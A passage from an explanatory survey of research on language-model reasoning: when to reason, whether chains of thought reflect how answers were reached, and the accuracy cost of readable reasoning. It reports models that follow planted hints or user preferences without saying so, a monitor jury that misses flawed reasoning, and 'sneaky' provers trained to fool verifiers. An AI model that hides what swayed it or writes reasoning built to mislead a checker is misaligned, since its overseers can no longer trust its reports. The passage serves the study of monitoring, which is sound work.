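But reasoning did help the models predict which people would score higher than others on a question. The correlation between predicted and real answers rose by 0.073 for Qwen 3 and 0.036 for Gemma 4, with no significant change for Ministral 3. A company dividing customers into groups might care more about this ranking than about average accuracy. Only the Gemma 4 comparison used the same weights in both modes. The other two used separately trained reasoning versions, so training could account for some of the difference.

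### Who decides whether to reason

The simplest way to choose how long a model reasons is to use a setting. In Gema and colleagues' 2025 tests, Claude models had an adjustable maximum number of reasoning tokens and an option to turn reasoning off. OpenAI's o-series had low, medium and high effort settings, but no "off". Models often stop well before the maximum. The same label can also mean different amounts of reasoning in different models, so it helps to record how many tokens each setting uses.

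A single setting works well when all the requests are similar. For mixed requests, a separate program called a router can choose a mode for each one by predicting, from the request alone, whether reasoning will help. A crude rule may be enough for some questions, such as Sprague and colleagues' equals-sign test for MMLU. But a router isn't always better than a fixed choice. When requests contained exact instructions, answering directly every time usually beat Li and colleagues' classifiers.

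The model can also learn to decide for itself whether to reason. Suppose training gives 1 point for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.05 for answering without reasoning. The model then earns more on average by answering directly whenever reasoning would raise its chance of being right by less than 5 percentage points. A larger bonus saves more tokens but leads to fewer correct answers.

Lai and Nissim compared their model with two that had learned to choose, AdaptThink and AutoThink. All three started from the same model:

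| Model | MATH-500 | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, always reasoning | 81.2% | 4,856 | 27.7% | 12,306 |
| AdaptThink | 86.0% | 2,511 | 34.8% | 9,279 |
| AutoThink | 83.8% | 2,128 | 31.7% | 8,167 |
| TACLer, block always off | 88.2% | 2,532 | 39.6% | 6,056 |

AdaptThink and AutoThink were both more accurate than the starting model and used fewer tokens. Some of the improvement probably came from their extra training on mathematics, not from choosing well when to reason. TACLer did even better without making that choice. Lai and Nissim left it to the user, partly because someone may want to see the full reasoning even for an easy problem, for example to check it or learn from it.

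They also estimated how much a perfect choice between TACLer's modes could add, by counting a problem as solved if either mode got it right. This gave 52.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 42.1% for always using the reasoning block. A real router is unlikely to gain the full 10 points, because some of them come from having two attempts. If each mode solved a problem half the time by luck, at least one would solve it 75% of the time, but a router could do no better than 50%.

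### A worked decision

Suppose a company has 1,000 questions for its model to answer. On the 200 that need calculation, the model gets 50% right when it answers directly and 85% when it reasons first. On the other 800, it gets 85% right with direct answers and 84% with reasoning. A direct answer takes 50 tokens, and an answer with reasoning takes 2,000. These numbers are invented.

| Policy | Right answers | Tokens | Share of the tokens for always reasoning |
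|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 780 | 50,000 | 2.5% |
| Always reason | 842 | 2,000,000 | 100% |
| Perfect router | 850 | 440,000 | 22% |
| Router that is right 90% of the time | 842 | 557,000 | 28% |

The last row assumes that the router classifies 90% of each kind of question correctly, so it sends 180 of the calculation questions and 80 of the others to reasoning. The company gets as many right answers as it would by always reasoning, and uses just over a quarter of the tokens.

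Saving tokens is a stronger reason to use a router than improving accuracy. Even a perfect router gets only 8 more answers right than always reasoning, because reasoning lowers accuracy on the 800 easier questions by only 1 point. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so the company shouldn't assume that reasoning really hurts accuracy on those questions.

Mistakenly answering a calculation question directly loses 0.35 right answers on average, while mistakenly reasoning about one of the other questions loses only 0.01 and uses 1,950 extra tokens. It therefore makes sense to reason when the type of question is unclear. A more cautious router that caught 98% of the calculation questions but also reasoned about a quarter of the others would get about 847 answers right, with 41% of the tokens that always reasoning would use.

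Whether those extra tokens are worthwhile depends on the value of a right answer. Let $g$ be the gain in the chance of being right, $v$ the value of a right answer, $c$ the price of a token and $t$ the number of extra tokens. Ignoring the delay, reasoning is worth its cost when

$$g\,v > c\,t$$

At $10 per million tokens, 1,950 extra tokens cost about 2 cents, so reasoning about a calculation question pays if a right answer is worth more than about 6 cents. If the company had to use one policy for all 1,000 questions, reasoning on every one would add 62 right answers for $19.50, or about 31 cents each. A person waiting for a reply may care more about the delay than the price.

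## Whether the written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A user who reads a chain of thought to check or understand an answer assumes it is faithful, meaning that the written steps reflect the process that produced the answer. A reasoning gain isn't enough to justify this assumption, because writing the chain could have improved the answers through the content of the steps, the extra computation, or some detail of wording that means nothing to a reader. The gain is also an average, so it doesn't show which answers depended on the steps.

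In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these possibilities by altering a model's chains of thought and recording how its answers changed. Each of their four tests can rule out one way for reasoning to be unfaithful. Passing all four wouldn't prove faithfulness, because the researchers had no independent record of how the model reached its answers.

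### Truncation, mistakes, paraphrase and filler

Lanham and colleagues mainly tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model trained with RLHF. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight tests and wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each.

If the reasoning is post-hoc, the answer is already settled, so changing the reasoning shouldn't change the answer. To check this, the researchers cut off each chain of reasoning after every sentence and asked for the answer immediately. They also had another model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake, and let the chat model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model used the altered figure to calculate 6%, which was not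 among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The last two columns show roughly how often each change led to a different answer, averaged over the places in the chain where the researchers made it. The gain is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| Test | Direct answer | With reasoning | Gain | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28 | 43 | 15.3 | 44 | 52 |
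| LogiQA (logical arguments) | 42 | 43 | 1.0 | 26 | 31 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 68 | 71 | 3.8 | 12 | 21 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71 | 66 | −4.7 | 12 | 23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 4.4 | 11 | 20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 | 84 | 2.7 | 7 | 15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88 | 90 | 2.3 | 5 | 11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.8 | 2 | 7 |

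The model relied heavily on its reasoning for AQuA but hardly at all for ARC Easy, where it almost always gave the same answer it would have given without the reasoning.

How much the model relied on its reasoning was only weakly related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. The model's reliance was second highest on LogiQA, but accuracy there rose by just 1 point, so the reasoning must have changed many answers with little effect on overall accuracy. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy, yet the model relied on it at least as much as it did on four of the tests where accuracy rose. The correlation between the accuracy gain and the effect of truncation, calculated from the table, is about 0.7 across all eight tests but about −0.1 without AQuA. A tester who finds no gain therefore can't conclude that the model ignored its reasoning.

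The mistakes test also wrongly counts a model as ignoring its reasoning when the model corrects an inserted mistake and so gives the same answer. This matters more for models trained to reason, which often correct themselves. Even post-hoc reasoning isn't necessarily false, since a model may reach an answer first and then accurately describe how it did so.

The other two tests examined whether something else in the chain could explain the gain. In one, a model that couldn't see the question paraphrased the chain's opening sentences, and the chat model continued from the new wording. Accuracy hardly changed, so the exact wording probably didn't carry information that a reader would miss. In the other, the researchers replaced the chain with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain for that question. This gave the model extra computation without content, and accuracy didn't rise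 on any benchmark. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, it fell slightly with longer rows.

### Larger models and easier questions

Lanham and colleagues then measured how often reasoning first changed the answer in models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tests, the model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, the answer changed less often as models got larger and as the sums got easier. This is probably because a more capable model can already answer many of these questions without the steps. The researchers concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

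This conclusion depends on why an answer changes or stays the same. A weak model that picks option A whatever the question will give the same answer with and without reasoning, and so will a strong model that can answer correctly without reasoning. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) reports that Bentham and colleagues repeated the test on three families of models in 2024 and corrected for preferences for particular options. The small models then looked much less unfaithful, and the corrected measure closely followed accuracy. It may therefore have measured a model's capability rather than the faithfulness of its reasoning.

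### Whether the words matter or only the extra computation

Wei and colleagues (2022) and Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that filler tokens did not improve their models' answers. More recent models can benefit from them.

Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

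The researchers also tested whether the filler helped only by putting the model into its reasoning mode, which its training may have favoured. They included the filler sentence once instead of repeating it, so the model was in the same mode and had no useful content to read, but had far fewer tokens in which to compute. It consistently did worse than with the repeated sentence, which is good evidence that the extra computation helped.

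On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved as filler increased to about 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No length of filler matched real reasoning, and Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the gain from reasoning to factual priming. Still, some of what reasoning adds to factual recall may not appear in the written text. The original reasoning may not have worked the same way as filler, since a model that has useful facts to read may depend less on the computation that extra tokens allow.

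Filler also helps with some problems that need several steps. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two large open models that had not gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning. They put dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer, and included five solved examples with the same kind of filler. These are some of the largest improvements in accuracy:

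| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

A typical problem in the first row is to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Filler before the problem didn't help, so the model needed the extra tokens after reading it. Scrambled sequences helped less than ordered ones.

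To see what the models were computing, Brauer and colleagues converted the internal activity at each layer and token position into the word or number it most resembled. In the addition problems, the first number appeared at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum wrong, both numbers usually appeared but the sum did not. The researchers also copied the activity at the filler positions from one question into another. This sometimes made the model give the answer to the first question, so the activity at those positions was affecting the answer.

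The same method produced some of the most direct evidence that written steps can be faithful. When DeepSeek V3 solved the equations in writing, each intermediate value appeared in its internal activity just before the model wrote it down. With filler, the values appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered directly, but were spread over more positions. In these problems, the written steps therefore showed when the model computed each value, while filler mostly gave it more positions in which to do the same computation it used to answer directly.

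Some filler results are harder to explain. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 points, but the results depended on the model, the task and the filler. For Qwen3-235B, all 17 kinds of filler helped with counting variables in code, and none helped with multi-step arithmetic. On multiplication, the kinds of filler that hurt most without solved examples in the prompt helped most with five or ten. Some multiplication gains remained when the researchers blocked the filler positions from drawing on the question, so computation about the question at those positions can't explain them. Some losses also had nothing to do with reasoning. Lists of words such as animals or fruits cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from about 90% to nearly zero because the model abandoned the required format.

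*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on MMLU and ARC from adding filler characters such as spaces, full stops or dashes, but much smaller gains for the larger Qwen2.5 models. The contrast with the 2023 results of Lanham and colleagues probably reflects differences in prompts as well as progress in models, since Lanham and colleagues gave no solved examples containing filler. These gains make it less clear that reasoning helps because of what the words say. But Baherwani and colleagues note that filler still can't match an ordinary chain of thought, and the content seems to be essential for problems with many dependent steps.

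### Planted hints

Another way to test faithfulness is to add a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. Researchers ask each question with and without the hint, keep the cases where it changed the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. For example, they made the answers to the solved examples in a prompt follow a pattern. Models often gave the answer that fit the pattern, but justified it in their written reasoning without mentioning the pattern.

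In 2025, Chen and colleagues (not the group that tested ChatGPT) applied the method to models trained to reason, using six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU and GPQA. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of reasoning that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long chain was not a sign that the model had disclosed the hint.

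Young repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its changed answers, the lowest share, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%, the highest, so the low figures from 2025 are not typical of every reasoning model. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. Models acknowledged "consistency" hints least often (35.5%), followed by hints that appealed to the user's opinion (53.9%). Young had expected the lowest rates for hints in metadata or hints about how a program would grade the answer.

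Young also ran a simple keyword search and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the separate reasoning blocks but only 28.6% of the replies. He suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that replies are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the reply will usually not learn about the hint.

### Preferences in emails and notes

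A hint may be easier to miss if it comes from a document instead of the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this with 15 open models, including several with hundreds of billions of parameters. One scenario concerned a county vote on resettling refugees. The model also received information about the user's political leaning, either in the user's message or in a document returned by a tool. This information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the leaning.

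The researchers asked more of the reasoning than a mention of the preference. The model had to state that it would tailor its answer. If $F$ is the share of answers that followed the preference, and $V$ the share of those in which the model stated this decision, then the share that followed it without saying so is

$$U = F(1 - V)$$

For example, if half of the answers follow the preference and the model states the decision in 60% of those, then $U$ is 20%.

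Every model stated the decision more often for plain summaries than for raw material, and more often when the preference was in the user's message than when it came from a tool. The difference between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. More reasoning effort made the two GPT-OSS models state the decision more often in every condition but didn't eliminate either difference. A different automatic judge gave higher rates for every model, but the main findings held.

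Some of the unstated cases may be harmless. Each preference had two sides, and only 43% to 58% of the answers, depending on the condition, took the side the user preferred. Some of those answers could have matched the preference by chance, in which case the model had no decision to report. The researchers used only scenarios in which the model took no firm position without the preference, which reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. The consistent pattern across all 15 models is more convincing than any single rate.

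A model can also omit a hint without writing false reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a missing hint alone doesn't prove that a chain of thought is unfaithful, and recommend also testing whether its steps affect the answer. Suppose a user's suggestion of C leads the model to look for arguments for C and base its answer on them. If the written reasoning omits the suggestion, it is incomplete but still contains steps that produced the answer. It would, however, mislead someone trying to find out whether the user's opinion had swayed the model.

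### Evidence from the model's confidence

Even within one chain, some steps may matter more than others. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this by corrupting one step, deleting everything after it, and checking how far the model's confidence in the right answer fell. They tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples from each of three tasks.

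Let $L$ be the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the best wrong one, adjusted so that the researchers could compare models. The effect of corrupting a step is

$$\frac{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupt}}}{|L_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

If the correct answer's lead falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 75. If the lead rises from 4 to 6, the effect is −50, which means the model was more confident in the correct answer without the correct step.

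On the school word problems of GSM8K, the average effect was above 96 for both Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, so these models depended heavily on their written steps. On PrOntoQA, which asks whether a statement follows from several others, the effect was 84.3 for Llama and 20.6 for DeepSeek-Coder. It was −52.5 for Gemma-2-9B, even though Gemma got 99% of the questions right. Gemma apparently worked out its answers without relying on the written steps, and the steps reduced its confidence in those answers.

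Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, after which further steps have little effect or a negative one. In GSM8K, this was the fifth of six steps. The evidence for a decline is weaker than it seems, because they define the horizon as the step with the largest effect, so every later step must have a smaller one. They also deleted all the steps after the one they corrupted, so the test combines the harm from a wrong step with the harm from missing steps. The last step of a short chain may only repeat a result the model has already written, which doesn't make it unfaithful.

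Other research supports the broader idea that a model may keep writing after it has settled on an answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes work by Boppana and colleagues, who call such reasoning "performative". They could read the final answer from a model's internal activity long before a person or program could tell it from the written reasoning. The later steps might still have served as a check, so an answer visible early isn't always final.

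### Whether these tests measure faithfulness

Researchers cannot directly observe the reasoning process that a chain of thought is supposed to reflect. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) states that there is no gold standard, so every current measure is a stand-in. The choice of stand-in can matter a great deal.

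Different methods of scoring the same reasoning can give different results. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three automatic classifiers to the 10,276 chains from his hint experiment. The overall faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints that appealed to the user's opinion, agreement between two classifiers was only 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A 10-point difference between two studies could therefore come entirely from how they scored the reasoning.

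Checking a measure requires a case where the right result is known. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tests several measures on two models, using labels of what the models had acknowledged in words to predict which should score as more faithful. Every measure found a significant difference between the models, but one, meant to show how much the answer depended on the chain, put them in the wrong order. The check also assumes that acknowledgement is a sign of faithfulness, which Zaman and Srivastava question.

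*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) instead had experts label individual chains by looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness. This can catch a chain that contradicts its own answer, but it may miss post-hoc reasoning that is fluent and consistent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that tests with a known right result apply mainly to the tasks they were built for. It also concludes that existing measures capture different aspects of faithfulness and that researchers should use several together. A claim that a model's reasoning is "70% faithful" therefore means little unless it names the test.

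Some claims about faithfulness are really about something else. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four properties:

| Property | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Visibility | Can anyone see the reasoning? |
| Faithfulness | Does the reasoning reflect the computation that produced the answer? |
| Localizability | Can researchers trace the behaviour to a small part of the network? |
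| Monitorability | Can a reader detect a particular behaviour better than a simple baseline would? |

In one experiment, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a direction in its internal activity associated with identifying a flaw. Suppressing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the written step reflected something the model used.

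Yet a jury of three OpenAI models couldn't reliably judge the analyses, even with the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. It put 42% of them in the right category, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have been right for 53%. It labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses from three models as incorrect. In one incorrect analysis, the model wrote that hidden null characters would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury accepted this claim, which was wrong because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. Two people given the same material agreed with each other much more closely than the jury agreed with either of them. Reasoning can therefore be at least partly faithful and still be too hard for a particular reader to check.

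Their other experiment had nearly the opposite result. A monitor could tell whether a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to trace the effect to a small part of the network. The cause could be spread across the network, so this failure doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful. The monitor's success also doesn't show that the reasoning helped it, because a rule that used only the final answer did just as well.

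Li and colleagues point out that a chat product may show users a summary in place of the original reasoning, and that the summary can remove signs of doubt or make the argument look more coherent than it was. Evidence about the original reasoning therefore doesn't automatically apply to what users see, though Li and colleagues didn't test such summaries.

### When the answer depends on the steps

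A chain of thought should reveal more when the model can't do the task without it, because the text then has to contain the results the model needs later. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites Emmons and colleagues (2025) and Von Arx (2025), who observed that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Their observation also fits the theory of why Transformers benefit from written steps on long sequential problems.

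Xin tested the idea on a task where every correct step is known. Four letters start in four numbered boxes, and the model has to track them through 2 to 24 swaps, writing the full arrangement after each one. Xin then replaced one arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. If it applied the remaining swaps to the wrong arrangement, it was relying on the written step. If it returned to the correct sequence, it must have kept track in some other way. Results for the post-trained Qwen3 models, with their separate reasoning mode off, were as follows:

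| Parameters | Right directly, 2 swaps | Right directly, 4 or more swaps | Right with written steps, 24 swaps | Followed the altered step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 17.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 23.3% | 5.0% | 44.7% | 85.4% |
| 4 billion | 46.3% | 4.8% | 85.0% | 91.3% |
| 8 billion | 44.7% | 5.1% | 69.3% | 94.1% |
| 14 billion | 58.3% | 3.9% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

Once there were four or more swaps, even the largest model did no better than guessing (4.2% correct) without written steps, but it was almost always right with written steps. It also followed the altered step almost every time. Gemma and Llama models showed the same increase with size.

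Small models may follow an altered step less often because they can't do the swaps, so Xin also checked just the problems where the model's own steps had been right up to that point. Among the models that could do the task reasonably well, reliance still increased with size. Much of the apparent conflict with Lanham and colleagues' finding comes from the difference in tasks. A larger model needs its reasoning less for school science that it already knows, but it still needs the steps for a long series of swaps and is better at using them.

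The argument has limits. Xin's prompt showed the model exactly how to write each step, and ordinary requests rarely have such a clear correct sequence. The largest models tested had 14 billion parameters, and direct accuracy on two swaps generally rose with size, so a much larger model might manage longer sequences without writing them down. The results with filler tokens suggest that some large models can already do several steps of other tasks internally. Whether a chain is necessary therefore has to be tested for each task and each new model.

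The written steps may also leave out part of how the model reached its answer, even when the answer depends on them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites an argument by Levy and colleagues that a chain of thought may be better understood as stored working than as an attempt to communicate. Working can be essential to a calculation and still omit why the model chose that calculation. For example, a planted hint could lead the model to a biased assumption, after which every written step might be necessary and follow correctly from the one before.

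A useful first check on how much to trust a model's reasoning as an explanation is to run the same questions without letting the model reason first. If direct answers are no better than guessing and answers after reasoning are mostly right, the model probably needed the steps, especially if filler of the same length doesn't help. If the model usually gives the same answer either way, the reasoning may still be a sound argument for the answer, but it is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

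## What readable and faithful reasoning costs in answer quality

Developers can change how a model reasons so that its chain of thought is easier to follow, or so that its answer depends more on the written steps. Both changes can lower accuracy. The measured loss ranges from almost nothing, when the model keeps its reasoning in one language, to about two thirds of the accuracy gained from reasoning, when it answers each part of a question separately.

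### Answering the parts of a question separately

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of reasoning in an Anthropic chat model trained with RLHF. One of their questions was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

- In an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one reply and then picks an answer.
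- In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model also writes a single reply, but as a series of smaller questions and answers. It asks when The Shins formed, answers 1996, asks when Paramore formed, and answers 2004.
- In factored decomposition, the model only lists the smaller questions. It then answers each one in a fresh conversation that doesn't include the original question. If a later question depends on an earlier answer, the model fills that answer in and repeats the process. At the end, it sees the original question again with all the smaller questions and answers, and picks an answer.

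The fresh conversations should limit the influence of anything misleading in the original prompt. If the user writes "I think the answer is No", the model doesn't see this remark while it works out when The Shins formed. It can still see the remark when it lists the smaller questions and when it picks the final answer.

The researchers used 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four tests. They inserted mistakes into the reasoning and cut it short, as Lanham and colleagues had done, and also had the user suggest a wrong answer. The prompts for all four methods in the table included solved examples:

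| | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Reliance on the full reasoning (higher means more) | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | −16.6 | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |

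Factored decomposition made the answer depend much more on the written steps and roughly halved the harm from a wrong suggestion, but it kept only 2.1 points of the 6.3-point gain from reasoning.

Chain-of-thought decomposition kept nearly all of the gain, but its effect on faithfulness was mixed. Inserted mistakes changed three times as many answers as with an ordinary chain of thought. But the user's suggestion also hurt the answers more, and the researchers never found it mentioned in the reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rate this method as more faithful overall because they average the measures. Someone worried mainly about a model agreeing with its user would prefer the ordinary chain of thought.

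Some of the lost accuracy looks avoidable. The model sometimes wrote smaller questions that made no sense without the original question, then asked them again after failing to get an answer. It had only a prompt and 14 solved examples to learn from, and the researchers suggest that training in decomposition might reduce the loss. Some loss may still remain, because hiding the original question removes useful context as well as misleading remarks.

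### Writing for a weaker checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied legibility, or how easily a reader can follow and check written reasoning. They first trained an OpenAI model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible.

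Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They became slower and less accurate as this training went on. The decline was largest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

To keep the solutions readable, the researchers trained the model (the "prover") together with a much smaller model (the "verifier"):

1. The verifier learns to score solutions by how likely they are to be correct, using equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
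2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it tries to be correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it tries to be wrong and still convince the verifier.
3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes these solutions, and the cycle repeats.

Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch. The prover's reward was

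$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A correct solution from the helpful prover therefore earns −1 if the verifier scores it as less convincing than average. This may explain some of the lost accuracy, because the prover gets no credit for a sound method that the verifier can't follow. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

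By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could judge the starting model's. The prover was substantially more accurate than the starting model, but less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this shortfall a "legibility tax".

The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining computation. When it had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check. The researchers say better training settings might have helped in both cases.

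The same training also made the sneaky solutions subtler, and contractors caught fewer of them in later rounds. This comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but the risk is plausible because the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts.

Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated the tax. They could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read, though they knew of no principled way to choose when. They also suggest letting one model reason in whatever way works best and training another to turn the result into a clear solution. This could avoid the loss of accuracy, and it would be enough for a user who only wants to check the answer. But it wouldn't show how the first model reached the answer, because the second model would write the clear solution afterwards.

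### Keeping the reasoning in one language

Because DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained R1:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point. A model that writes a tenth of its reasoning in another language loses 0.1 points, so switching languages increases its expected score only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

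*DeepSeek-R1* describes a test of this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model mixed languages more and more as training continued without the reward, but its language stayed consistent when the reward was added. The reward left accuracy in mathematics about the same and slightly lowered accuracy in coding.

The results for the full-sized models are harder to interpret. The language reward was only one of the additions DeepSeek made to R1's training. These were some of the scores, as percentages:

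| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the first reinforcement learning stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (a Chinese mathematics competition) | 88.1 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

After all the training, the more readable model was still worse at science and one mathematics competition, but much better at programming. The models differ in too many ways to attribute any of these differences to readability, so the small test is better evidence of how the language reward affects answer quality.

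### Scoring legibility and coverage

Developers need an easy-to-run measure to track whether changes in training make reasoning less readable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether the reasoning contains every step that person would need to reach the answer.

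The Google DeepMind researchers illustrate the difference between legibility and coverage with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4. If the model writes only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5", it gets 4 for legibility but only 2 for coverage, because it doesn't explain where the 25 came from. A complete solution in German to a question in English gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

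Another model assigns the scores. It grades answers only to difficult questions, because the tested model may not need the reasoning it writes for easy ones. It also skips wrong answers, because they often come with confused reasoning and including them would partly measure the tested model's ability.

To check the grader, the researchers damaged good chains of thought on purpose. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language sharply lowered the legibility score, and removing important steps lowered the coverage score. They then tested five models on hard questions in mathematics, science and other subjects. The average scores, as percentages of the maximum, were:

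| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

These models could solve hard problems while writing reasoning that was almost entirely readable, so strong performance doesn't require obscure reasoning. The exceptions were mostly gaps in the reasoning. Qwen3 sometimes guessed a crucial step without marking it as a guess, and GPT-OSS sometimes gave a solution that did not appear in its reasoning. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may score differently.

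High scores don't prove that the reasoning is faithful, because a model that reached its answer in some other way would still get full marks if it then wrote a complete, correct derivation. The grader can also fill in a missing step and overlook that a person couldn't. On multiple-choice questions, an answer described as a guess gets full marks for coverage, even if the description is false. Emmons and colleagues accept this loophole to avoid penalising honest guesses, and recommend checking that few answers are described this way.

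### Shortening the reasoning

Developers often train models to reason in fewer tokens to save time and money. A shorter chain of thought might leave out something that a reader needs. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 2,223 competition mathematics problems using three methods:

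- ThinkPrune cuts off every reply at a fixed length and rewards it only if it contains a correct answer.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises replies that are longer or shorter than that.
- A group length penalty compares several replies to the same problem. It gives a bonus to the shorter correct ones and penalises the longer ones.

The researchers tested the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which made five versions of each model and 15 in all.

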